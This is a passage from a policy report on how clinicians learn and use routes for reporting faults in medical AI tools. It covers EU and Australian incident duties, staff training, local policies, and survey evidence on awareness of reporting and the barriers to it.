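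When a clinician reports a suspected serious incident, the national authority makes sure the manufacturer is informed. The manufacturer must then file its own report or explain why it considers the incident not serious. If the authority disagrees, it can require a report and an investigation. A clinician's report can therefore lead to an investigation even when the manufacturer has already dismissed the complaint.

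In the EU, as in Britain, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the maker's intended purpose. Tools that analyse scans for signs of disease are devices, while software that only stores or transcribes information usually is not. EU authorities do not have to follow the MHRA's examples of exempt scribes.

### Incident duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most tools that read medical images are high-risk because EU device law requires an independent body to assess them before sale. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk, but ordinary AI scribes and general chatbots usually are not.

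Serious incidents under the Act include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The "provider", usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to a national authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone may have died because of the system. A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer". If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The device regulation does not place this direct legal duty on hospitals.

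To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act limits incident notifications for AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI image reader misses a bleed and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports it under device law. If the tool systematically misses disease in patients of one ethnic group, the Act might require a report as well. A radiologist at one hospital is unlikely to see enough cases to spot that pattern, so the provider or the hospital would have to compare results between groups.

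In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals therefore do not yet have to report under them. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, which could mean that the reporting duty never applies to image readers.

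The large models behind many chatbots come under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents and possible corrections to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. But a developer may never learn that a chatbot's answer harmed a patient unless the doctor or the hospital tells the developer.

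A hospital can take on the developer's role without intending to. If it turns a general chatbot into a tool for triaging emergency patients, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. Once the rules apply, it would have to report serious incidents itself.

### An Australian duty on hospitals

Since 21 March 2026, health services run by the Australian state of New South Wales have had to report serious adverse events involving high-risk medical devices, according to the *Foresight Newsletter* (2026). Staff enter the event in ims+, the state's incident system. The state's Clinical Excellence Commission shares it with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the national regulator.

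A nurse in Sydney can therefore inform both the hospital and the regulator with one report, whereas a nurse in London may need to file both an incident report and a Yellow Card. Britain could do the same without making reporting compulsory if hospital systems automatically sent device reports to the MHRA.

A reporting duty limited to serious events and high-risk devices would not cover most of the AI faults that clinicians correct in drafts. But it would give hospitals a reason to train staff, and the regulator grounds to ask why a large hospital has reported nothing.

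### Where three faults could go

The table starts from a fault that a clinician has already recorded in the hospital's incident reporting system and reported to the vendor. The scribe only transcribes and summarises, and nobody markets the chatbot for medical use.

| Fault | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulated image reader misses a bleed on a brain scan | Yellow Card in England and Wales; IRIC in Scotland | The hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer of a death, and the manufacturer of a serious injury. Clinicians can also use MedWatch or ECRI, and the hospital can use its PSO | National device authority; compulsory for hospitals in some countries. AI Act duties due from August 2028, limited to fundamental rights |
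| A plain scribe writes the wrong dose in a letter | LFPSE in England, usually through the hospital's system. Yellow Card if the clinician suspects that the product is a device | ECRI, or a PSO through the hospital | Usually no dedicated EU route; national patient safety system where one exists. Device authority if the product may be a device |
| A general chatbot invents a drug interaction | LFPSE in England if the answer harmed a patient or could have done | ECRI, or a PSO through the hospital | National patient safety system where one exists. The developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the AI Office |

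## How clinicians are told where to report

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a letter drafted by an ambient scribe may be able to report it through an incident form, the vendor's support desk or a national scheme. The doctor first has to learn that these routes exist and that they accept reports of AI faults. The doctor could learn this from induction, e-learning, the hospital's AI policy, training when a tool goes live, professional guidance, a notice on the screen or a colleague. Several of these sources explain how to check an AI tool's output but not what to do about an error.

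### General AI training and instruction in reporting

General AI training covers how the tools work, where they tend to fail and how to protect patients' data. A doctor who has taken a good course might know that an AI scribe can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and so read every dose carefully. But the same doctor might correct the letter without reporting the error, because the course covered only the safety of the doctor's own notes.

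Instruction in reporting is shorter and more local. After it, a clinician should know:

- which form or inbox to use, where to find it, and that it accepts AI faults
- which faults to report, including corrected ones that keep coming back or could have harmed someone
- that a suspicion is enough, without proof that the AI tool caused the error
- what to save, such as the original draft, before the software deletes it
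- when to stop using the tool, and whom to phone if other patients may be at risk
- who will inform the vendor and the regulator
- how the hospital treats staff who report their own mistakes, and when to expect a reply

Most of this guidance would fit on one page. For the prednisolone letter, a hospital might ask staff to file a medication incident, name the AI scribe, attach the original draft and let the safety team contact the vendor. The details differ between hospitals, so a national course cannot cover them all, and a locum who works at three hospitals may need three versions of the page.

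### How much training clinicians get

In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, surveyed its UK members about AI. *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents said they needed training in clinical AI tools. Asked whether they had access to it, 66% said no, 28% did not know and 6% said yes. The "don't know" answers are a bad sign for reporting, because physicians cannot have learned where to report from training they have never heard of.

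The Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* (2026) reports that the college emailed the survey to 18,808 clinically active members and fellows. It does not give the number who answered the training question, but no AI question with a published count had more than 578 responses, about 3% of those invited. Physicians with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also 18 months old, and access to training may have improved since. The 6% who had access to training had it for AI tools generally, and that training may not have included how to report a fault.

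Training at work is also less likely to reach clinicians who bring their own tools, because a hospital is unlikely to run launch training for a tool it has not approved. These clinicians need to learn where to report some other way. In the same survey, 305 physicians answered a question about personal AI tools. Of these, 69% used products such as ChatGPT for clinical questions and 21% used a personal ambient scribe. A later survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools for healthcare, reached 518 health professionals and administrators in December 2025. Seventeen percent had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*.

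New doctors may be better prepared, because the British government has promised to overhaul medical curricula to include comprehensive training in AI. The Royal College of Physicians wants the new curricula to cover how algorithms work, their limitations and biases, regulation, clinical accountability and data safety, but its list does not include reporting faults. The college separately recommends that NHS organisations create feedback loops through which clinicians can report potential risks, and share the findings with other hospitals and suppliers. Unless someone combines the two recommendations, medical schools could teach students to recognise a biased algorithm without teaching them where to report it.

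Others have asked for the missing part, including the AI and Digital Healthcare Group in Birmingham and the inspector general who reviewed chat assistants at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA).

### Induction and launch training

Hospitals commonly introduce new staff to the incident reporting system at induction. But a nurse who learned to use the form before the hospital bought an AI scribe has to work out alone that it also accepts reports of AI faults. The inspectors found no VHA reports that mentioned AI, which suggests that staff do not reliably realize this, although some may not have noticed the faults.

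Training at the launch of a tool is a better opportunity, because everyone who will use it has a reason to attend. Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for health and social care, has described what such training could include. It published the country's first national guidance on AI in these services on 30 July 2026 (O'Shea, *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare*, 2026). According to HIQA's announcement, the final guidance gives examples of good practice for services and staff under four principles: accountability, human rights, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness.

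HIQA published its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* for consultation in January 2026, and its wording may differ from the final text. Under the draft, staff should stop using a tool that is not working as intended, escalate their concerns and report any incidents, following their own service's policies in each case. Training "may include" how to address and report concerns, so each service can leave this out.

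A fictional case in the draft is much more specific. Dr Kumar, a radiologist at the invented Templeville Hospital, starts using an AI tool that improves the quality of MRI images. She first takes mandatory training that hospital managers developed with the company behind the tool. It covers how the tool works, its benefits and risks, and how the hospital will keep it safe:

1. Every week, each radiologist compares a small sample of AI-enhanced images with the originals and records the findings in a departmental log.
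2. A monthly meeting reviews the tool's performance.
3. If the tool is not working as expected, radiologists tell the clinical director, who takes the problem to the hospital's clinical governance committee.
4. The committee decides what to do, which may include suspending the tool, reviewing affected scans, and notifying patients and regulators.

Dr Kumar therefore leaves the training knowing what to check, where to write it down, whom to tell and what could happen next. The joint authorship is sensible because the company knows how its images can go wrong, but only the hospital can say who its clinical director is. A vendor that trains staff without the hospital's involvement may direct them to its own support desk, and the hospital's safety team could then miss the report.

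The shared log would also make faults easier to find. Suppose the tool distorts one image in 100. A radiologist who checks five images a week has about a 5% chance of seeing a distorted one in a given week. If ten radiologists each check five, the chance that at least one of them sees the fault is about 40%.

The Templeville route depends on the clinical director, who also set up the working group that evaluated the tool and might be reluctant to hear that it has failed. The case does not mention the hospital's ordinary incident system, so a serious fault could reach the governance committee without the patient safety team knowing. The case also does not include a faster route for a fault that could harm the next patient.

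It would also be hard to copy in a small GP practice, which has no clinical director or governance committee. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims, asked for the final guidance to work outside hospitals too. Its deputy medical director said in *AI guidance for healthcare providers must be clear and accessible to all* that busy professionals would look to the guidance to learn what is expected of them. HIQA does describe a home care service where staff learn to identify and respond to poor performance by an app that warns of health problems, but it does not specify whom a care worker should tell.

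Ireland's public health service, the HSE, is training staff in AI literacy and giving many of them access to tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to its strategy, *The artificial intelligence strategy for healthcare in Ireland 2026 2030*. A course that introduces thousands of staff to a chat assistant would be a convenient place to show them the incident form.

### Local policies and notices on the screen

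Many clinicians do not know of any AI policy where they work. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health between 11 and 14 March 2026. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 48% of these clinicians used generative AI every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it (21% of physicians and 36% of nurses).

Clinicians who knew of a policy answered questions about its contents. The last column of the table shows their answers as approximate shares of all clinicians surveyed.

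| What the policy covered | Share of clinicians who knew of a policy | Share of all clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and unapproved tools | 51% | 14% |
| Checking the accuracy and reliability of output | 35% | 9% |
| Responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools | 22% | 6% |

TechTarget reports that only about one clinician in 11 knew of a policy that covered checking accuracy. This is the nearest topic to policies that explain how to report a fault, for which it gives no figure.

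The survey measured what clinicians knew, so some of the other 73% probably work for organisations that have a policy they have never seen. Such a policy does little to help them report a problem. Wolters Kluwer says the sample came from across the United States, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The sponsor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells medical reference content and AI tools, and its chief executive responded to the survey by calling for visible governance and "trusted content".

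Some policies, such as Duke Health's, include a reporting route. Under the Irish draft, each service should give its staff a list of the AI tools it has authorised. Hospitals without a long policy could start by adding a reporting contact beside each tool on such a list. This would take little work, and a clinician who found a fault would know whom to contact.

Reporting instructions inside the tool let clinicians see where to report an error while they are looking at it. A reminder to review the draft before signing does not help with reporting. A label marking the note as AI-generated does not help either, because a pharmacist who traces a wrong dose to the AI scribe still has to find out where to report it.

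A more useful notice would link to the hospital's own form, with the product, version and time already filled in. Some of the radiology departments in Chow, Lee and Wu's interviews used a QR code that opened a short form. The notice should also make clear whether the report goes to the hospital or only to the vendor.

### Professional guidance

Professional guidance applies wherever a clinician works, including in organisations with no AI policy. In Britain, the General Medical Council's guidance on medicines and devices requires doctors to report device incidents nationally and under their employer's local procedures. It also covers near misses. Doctors should check that patient safety incidents reach the relevant national system, especially if their workplace does not forward them automatically.

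The guidance does not mention AI, so doctors have to work out how it applies. The prednisolone letter is a fairly easy case. It was a near miss involving a medicine, so the doctor must report it locally whether or not the scribe is legally a medical device. If a plain scribe instead adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, and the patient has an unnecessary scan, the event involves neither a medicine nor a fault in a regulated device. The doctor would have to recognise it as a patient safety incident and, in England, make sure it reaches the national service for recording such events.

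Named routes can also go out of date, as the guidance's reference to Northern Ireland's former adverse incident centre shows.

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, tested ideas for guidance that would apply to every health profession. They argue that separate rules from each regulator could make practice inconsistent in teams where doctors, nurses and radiographers work together. Their pilot survey ran from May to June 2024 and had 42 respondents, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals.

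One proposed rule was that professionals should mitigate AI problems, such as suspected errors or bias, and report them, for example through the Yellow Card scheme. Thirty-two respondents rated this essential, eight important and one somewhat important, and one did not answer. One respondent wrote that professionals need to know their reporting responsibilities, and that the process must be "simple and easy to access" for people short of time. Respondents also repeatedly said that professionals would need training before they used AI.

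The respondents agreed with a principle, but they were a small group who came mostly through social media and existing networks. The question combined reducing a problem with reporting it, and it did not test whether anyone knew how to send a Yellow Card. Smith and Ives treat the results as a starting point for a larger study and do not claim that the respondents represent clinicians or the public.

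The Yellow Card example also shows that guidance on AI can quickly need revision. Since the July 2026 guidance on scribes, a nurse who was taught to report all AI faults through Yellow Card would often send reports about plain scribes to a regulator with no power over those tools. Smith and Ives suggest that a working group could keep shared guidance up to date without rewriting each profession's code of conduct. The guidance could then state the duty to report, while a regularly updated web page lists the current routes.

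### Colleagues and local champions

Clinicians also learn from the people who work near them. In the radiology departments Chow and colleagues studied that had a local AI lead, radiologists could just tell the lead about a problem, without having to remember a policy.

Reporting to a local lead works best when the lead has paid time for the role and a deputy. Otherwise clinicians may have no one to report to at night, during holidays or when the lead changes jobs. A lead who persuaded the hospital to buy the tool may also explain away its faults. The lead should therefore enter reports in the hospital's system, where the safety team can see them.

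Online groups can spread the same knowledge more widely. On the busy Veterans Affairs discussion site for its chat assistant, a pinned post with a link to the incident form and an example of an AI fault could have reached more of the tool's users than a new policy.

Colleagues can also show that reporting is worth the effort. At an Irish health conference in February 2026, Ronan Glynn of the consultancy EY said that clinicians must be confident that someone will act on the problems they raise and improve the technology (O'Shea, 2026, *AI in healthcare*). A lead can give them reason for that confidence by pointing to a recent report that led to a changed setting.

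### The EU duty on staff AI literacy

Hospitals in the European Union have a legal duty to teach their staff about AI. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

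EU legislators adopted a weaker AI literacy requirement on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Since 27 July, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces the new text in its guidance, *AI literacy*. The measures must take account of what staff already know, the setting, and the people on whom staff will use the AI.

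The duty covers chat assistants and regulated devices, small practices and large hospitals, and contractors who use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as an agency nurse using a hospital's AI scribe. It already applies, unlike the Act's incident-reporting duties for hospitals, which have been postponed.

But the Act does not prescribe what staff must learn. It defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A hospital could probably comply with a course that explains hallucinations but does not show staff the incident form. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests three stages of training: the basics of data and AI, the risks and legal status of the tools in use, and material for particular roles. Its list of topics, which it describes as neither binding nor exhaustive, does not include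 reporting faults.

Leaving the course content open is reasonable, because a receptionist who uses a translation tool and a radiologist who uses an image reader need different training. The requirement to consider the setting also gives hospitals a reason to cover reporting, since an unreported fault in a clinical tool can harm the next patient. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The examples or the recommendations could include a hospital course that teaches staff where to report.

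The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record what their training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, partly because poor AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. An attendance list would not show that a nurse can find the right form. A hospital could check that in a few minutes at the end of the course by having everyone open the incident system and file a practice report about an invented wrong dose.

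## How many clinicians know the routes

There appears to be no large, representative survey in any country of whether clinicians know how to report a fault in an AI tool. The closest evidence is a questionnaire that 109 staff in one Romanian healthcare network answered in 2026. Surveys about laboratory equipment, medication errors and ordinary incident forms show how many people know comparable reporting routes, but none concerned AI.

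Knowing a route means knowing that it exists and that it accepts AI faults, and being able to use it. A nurse may know about the hospital's incident form but not know that it covers the ambient scribe, or may know both but be unable to find the form. A survey that measures only whether staff have heard of incident reporting will therefore overestimate how many could report an AI fault.

Larger British surveys have mostly asked what doctors think of AI. When the Royal College of Physicians asked 541 UK physicians in June 2025 about their concerns, 73% chose the risk of error. In Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 69% of GPs who used tools chosen by their practice worried about clinical errors, as did 83% of GPs who used no AI. Many doctors evidently expect these tools to make mistakes, but these figures don't show whether they would know where to report one. Annual research by the regulator,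 the GMC, could help fill the gap. Its *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 4,600 UK doctors, enough to give a reliable national figure if the survey included a question about reporting.

### The Romanian study

The questionnaire ran from February to May 2026 in public hospital units, private clinics and academic departments affiliated with a medical university in Timișoara. The researchers analysed answers from 109 people, 72 of whom were clinicians. The other 37 worked in management, legal and compliance, or IT and data.

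*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports two measures related to awareness, both on a scale from 1 to 5. "Reporting readiness" averages four items on whether respondents felt they had access to reporting pathways, templates and oversight. "Disclosure confidence" measures how able they felt to explain, document and report an AI error to patients and to their institution.

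| Role | People | Reporting readiness | Disclosure confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 27 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Allied health professionals | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Physicians | 33 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Managers | 16 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| IT and data staff | 10 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Legal and compliance staff | 11 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Everyone | 109 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Overall, the clinicians averaged about 2.8 for readiness and the other staff 3.3. The people most likely to notice a fault in a patient's notes therefore felt they had the least access to reporting. Because the groups are small, the one-point gap between nurses and legal staff in the sample is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

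The researchers asked nurses for their opinions about access and did not have them name or open a form, so a score of 2.6 does not mean that about half of them knew where to report. The scale also cannot separate what nurses know from what their workplace provides. A nurse who knows that her clinic has no reporting template may give a lower score than a colleague who only assumes that a form exists. Despite its name, the scale does not measure willingness to report.

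The questionnaire also included a test of 20 right-or-wrong questions on who is responsible when an AI tool contributes to harm, including duties to report serious incidents. The average score was 11.6, with nurses at 9.8 and legal and compliance staff at 16.1. People who scored higher tended to report greater readiness, but the link was weak once the researchers accounted for professional role (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The weak link is unsurprising, because a physician can understand EU device law without knowing which inbox the hospital uses for reports.

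### Experience, training and readiness

The 43 Romanian respondents who had witnessed an AI error or near miss averaged 3.2 for reporting readiness, compared with 2.8 for the other 66. This may be because seeing an error prompts people to find out where to report it.

The difference could also arise the other way round. People who already know the reporting route may be more likely to recognise an AI error because they learned what one looks like when they learned the route. A compliance officer may have witnessed more errors and learned more about reporting because both are part of the job. Using AI could have a similar effect. The 47 respondents who used AI at work averaged 3.1 for readiness, against 2.8 for non-users, and they presumably had more opportunities to see it fail. The researchers collected all the answers at one time and did not adjust this comparison for role or use, so the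 study cannot show which explanation is right.

Evidence on training is weaker still. Thirty-nine respondents (35.8%) had received some training in AI errors, but the study does not compare their readiness with that of untrained colleagues. Its closest analysis sorted respondents into three groups by their answers on six measures, one of which was readiness. In the group with the highest average readiness (3.4), 51% had received training, compared with 17% in the group with the lowest (2.2).

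Training may have helped, but the groups also differed in their trust in AI, their knowledge of the law and their willingness to use the tools. Staff who like AI may sign up for courses and also view their employer's arrangements more favourably. A clinic that organises training may also be more likely to have a reporting form. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure readiness before and after a course, and compare the change with the change in a similar group that had not yet taken the course.

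The researchers recruited whoever was available, with quotas for each role, and warn that people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. They call the study exploratory and advise against using it to guide hospital policy yet. The study does give a reason to ask nurses as well as doctors about reporting in any larger survey.

### British laboratory staff and the Yellow Card scheme

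Laboratory analysers and test kits are medical devices, so staff can report faults in them through the Yellow Card scheme, as they can for an AI image reader. The Patient Focused Laboratory Medicine Group surveyed UK laboratory staff about the scheme between 26 February and 29 March 2026. *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics* (2026) gives the results, which show how many people hear of a reporting route but don't use it, though they do not concern AI.

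| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 321 | – | 100% |
| Knew of the scheme | 207 | 64% | 64% |
| Had ever filed a Yellow Card | 66 | 32% | 21% |
| Used the scheme regularly | About 15 | 23% | 5% |

Of the respondents who had never filed a report, 140 knew of the scheme and 114 had not heard of it. One other respondent could not remember. Even if better publicity had reached all 114, and they had filed at the same rate as colleagues who knew of the scheme, the number who had ever filed would have risen only from 66 to about 102, which is less than a third of the sample.

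Some of the 140 may have had nothing to report or left it to a colleague. One respondent described the Yellow Card as something a laboratory director can raise. Most of the 66 people who had ever filed one had not done so in the previous 12 months. The share who filed regularly, 5%, is a poor measure of success, because few people should need to file in a well-run laboratory with reliable equipment. The group still expected more reports, because national quality checks had found several tests whose results had shifted enough over the previous year to change patients' treatment.

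The survey also shows that someone can know of a scheme without knowing what it covers. The researchers asked respondents who had heard of the Yellow Card to describe its purpose in their own words, without looking it up. Of the 200 who answered, 21% mentioned only medicines. Another 134 people (67%) mentioned medical devices or laboratory work, which is 42% of the full sample. The rest gave a general answer or did not know. Others may have known that the scheme covered devices and not thought to mention it, but the true share who knew this is probably below the 64% who recognised the name.

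About 10% of those who had heard of the scheme did not know who ran it. More than half of those who did not know had worked in the profession for over 15 years and held senior posts.

People who had filed a report disagreed about how easy it was. Some found the online form quick, but one "did not know the answer to half of the questions". Another said that some drop-down lists did not always contain the right option. A radiologist who has to describe an AI tool as "standalone software" could have the same problem.

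Anyone working in UK laboratory medicine could answer the survey, and clinical biochemists made up 69% of respondents. The group does not know how many people saw the invitation, which circulated mainly through quality-assessment organisations, a professional mailing list, LinkedIn and word of mouth. People reached through these channels probably know more about reporting than their colleagues, so awareness among all laboratory staff may be lower than 64%.

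The figures may not apply to ward doctors or GPs. Many of them know the Yellow Card as a way to report side effects, so more may recognise the name, but more may also think it covers only medicines. The MHRA's 2025 request for GPs to report AI inaccuracies, which Pulse covered, could have corrected that impression, but there appears to be no figure for how many GPs saw it.

### Ordinary incident forms

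Hospital staff would normally report a fault in an AI scribe or chat assistant through their incident reporting system. The share of staff who can report AI faults this way therefore can't be higher than the share who can use the system at all.

That limit varies widely. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier research on hospital nurses, includes these results:

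- In Ethiopia, 43% did not know where to find an incident form or how to submit one.
- In Italy, 40% knew of the online reporting system.
- In Iran, 95% knew of the reporting system and 60% had used it.
- In Malta, 72% knew where to find the form and 77% had completed one.

The Maltese figures imply that at least 5% of the nurses had completed a form but did not know where to find one when surveyed. A colleague may have handed them the form, or the hospital may have moved it since. Someone who has filed a report before may therefore not be able to file one today.

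These studies show why a hospital should not assume that its staff know the basics. Most nurses in the Italian study would have needed to learn about the reporting system itself before a reminder that it accepts AI faults could help. The studies used different questions, so their results cannot be used to rank the countries.

*Medication error reporting in Ghana*, a survey of health professionals at several centres, found that 62.6% knew of a system for reporting medication errors, 46.8% knew how to get the form and 29.7% had completed one. If everyone who knew how to get the form also knew of the system, about a quarter of those who knew of the system did not know how to get the form, which a question about awareness alone would not have shown.

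These figures don't account for clinicians who may know a reporting route but not realise that it covers AI tools. Suppose 90% of a hospital's nurses can find and complete the incident form, but only half of them realise that it covers AI tools. Then only 45% would know they could use it to report a faulty draft from an AI scribe. An ordinary staff survey would produce the reassuring 90% figure, but nobody appears to have measured how many clinicians realise that incident forms cover AI tools.

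### Awareness of AI policies in the United States

Some workplace AI policies include a reporting route. In March 2026, 27% of US clinicians knew of an AI policy where they worked, up from 21% in 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Another 44% said their organisation had no published policy, and 29% did not know whether it had one.

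The share of doctors who knew of a policy rose from 14% to 21%, and the share of nurses from 26% to 36%. At that pace, it would take nearly eight years for three-quarters of doctors to know of one, although a few large employers could speed this up considerably by telling their staff. These figures are a poor guide to reporting itself, because a policy may omit it and a nurse who has never seen the policy may know the incident form well.

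American nurses were more likely than doctors to know of a policy, whereas Romanian nurses felt less prepared to report than physicians did. The two surveys measured different things in different health systems, so both results could be right. Together, they give reason not to assume that one profession always knows more.

### Demand for a feedback channel

American physicians have said they want somewhere to take problems with AI. In the American Medical Association's autumn 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians, 88% said a designated feedback channel was important in helping them adopt AI tools. Henry (2025) reports in *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* that this was the highest-rated need.

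*Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a presentation of the results, lists ten requirements that between 79% and 88% of physicians considered important. A feedback channel came first at 88%, and data privacy came second at 85%. Because support was high for all ten, the 88% does not show that physicians would choose a feedback channel over, say, better integration with their record system.

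The American Medical Association repeated the question in early 2026, and 1,490 physicians answered. It again lists a feedback channel among the top requirements but does not publish a percentage for it. The two highest-ranked factors were proven safety and effectiveness, at 88%, and data privacy, at 86%, so the share for a feedback channel was probably no higher than 86%. That would be a small drop from 2024 and could easily be chance. Physicians also ranked seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI. Clear rules on liability came first, followed by monitoring of tools after launch, including the reporting of adverse events.

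A doctor could call a reporting channel important because their hospital already has an excellent one, so wanting a channel does not mean lacking one or not knowing of one. The question also did not specify the kind of channel. Some physicians may have wanted a way to report risks to patients, and others a help desk they could call. Lozovatsky, a vice president at the association, told Henry that feedback loops were needed both locally and nationally.

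In the 2024 survey, 42% of physicians were not certain whether they used AI tools for clinical purposes, which also makes awareness of the reporting routes hard to measure. Someone who is unsure whether a program uses AI cannot reliably say where to report an AI fault, although they might still report the program's errors as an ordinary software problem.

### What a direct survey would need to ask

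Each of the existing surveys covers only part of what a clinician needs to know:

| Survey | Knows that a route exists | Knows that it covers AI | Can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian healthcare staff | Combined with the workplace's actual arrangements in one readiness score | Not measured separately | Self-rated, as part of disclosure confidence |
| British laboratory staff | Yes | No, but descriptions of the scheme show whether people connect it with devices | Only among people who had filed a report |
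| Nurses in the international review | In some studies | No | In some studies, by asking about finding or submitting the form |
| Health professionals in Ghana | Yes | No | Partly, by asking about access to the form |
| US clinicians on AI policies | No | No | No |
| US physicians on feedback channels | No | No | No |

It is hard to measure how many clinicians know the routes with a yes-or-no question, because the right answer depends on the tool. In Britain, the Yellow Card scheme covers an AI image reader but not a scribe that only summarises. A better survey would describe a specific fault, such as a scribe that writes 50 mg of prednisolone instead of 15 mg, and ask where the respondent would report it. Researchers could then compare the answer with the routes at the respondent's hospital. This would distinguish a nurse who does not know the route from one whose hospital has none, which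 the Romanian scale cannot do.

To measure ability as well, the researchers could ask a random sample of staff to find the form and complete a test report without help from colleagues. The sample would need to include night staff, locums and people who use no approved AI tool, since a volunteer sample could miss them. A hospital could test 100 people in a few days. If 40 of them succeeded, the share of all its staff who could do the same would probably be between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to show that many staff need help.

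## Why known routes go unused and what raises reporting

Many clinicians who know where to report a problem still do not report it. Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 staff at a large British hospital for *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals*. Of these, 68 were familiar with the incident reporting system, but only 50 had filed a report in the previous year, and many of those had filed just one. Reasons for not reporting included lack of time, fear of repercussions and uncertainty about what to report.

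No single reason seems to explain most underreporting. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* gives the most important reasons cited by 232 nurses who had left such exposures unreported. The most common, cited by only 14%, was that the process was too long or complicated. Another 12.5% did not know how or where to report, and the same share feared blame. Removing any one of these obstacles would probably have led few of the nurses to report.

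Neither survey concerned AI. Most of the evidence on these barriers comes from ordinary incidents, laboratory tests and the side effects of medicines.

### Time and awkward forms

In the survey by Mahajan and colleagues, 45 of the 73 staff said a report took between 5 and 20 minutes. That is a long time to spend on a fault that took seconds to correct, and it could cancel out the time the tool saves. Studies of ambient scribes have found savings of almost nothing to 22 minutes a day, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A doctor who filed two ten-minute reports a day would lose nearly all of even the largest saving.

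Staff spend some of this time re-entering information the hospital already holds. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on the English NHS, describes focus groups with 52 staff at a mental health and community trust. They called time the biggest barrier to reporting and resented retyping details from other record systems. Maternity staff in *Beyond the report*, an interview study, also complained of complex forms and trouble logging in.

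A badly designed form can also produce bad data. One respondent to *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics* said that some questions were impossible to answer for laboratory products, so people left them blank, entered zero or guessed. The same could happen if a hospital made "software version" a compulsory field for faults in an AI scribe, and a guessed version is worse than a blank for someone trying to trace a faulty update.

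The people who process reports have similar problems. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments from 117 users in two Finnish regions. Some managers who handled reports said the software was slow, crashed and had too many fields. One printed the reports, worked on paper and typed the results in afterwards. A dozen extra fields about AI would add to this work unless software filled most of them in.

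Making a report quicker helps only up to a point, because most AI outputs go unrated even when a rating takes one click. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians could rate each of an AI assistant's responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses and gave a thumbs down to only 1,069, or about seven in every 1,000 responses. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians tried a purpose-built survey about errors in AI-drafted notes and completed it for 4.7% of 7,545 notes. The two projects used different tools in different settings, so the gap between these rates does not show how much the survey's extra questions reduced reporting.

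Convenience seemed to matter in an Israeli study of how staff report drug side effects. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) compared the internal medicine staff of one hospital with those of two others over 17 months. The first hospital had lectures, posters, text-message reminders and a paper binder on each ward for reports. Its staff filed 288 reports, 285 in the binders and three through the health ministry's website. Staff at the other two hospitals, who had no binders, filed 48 through the website.

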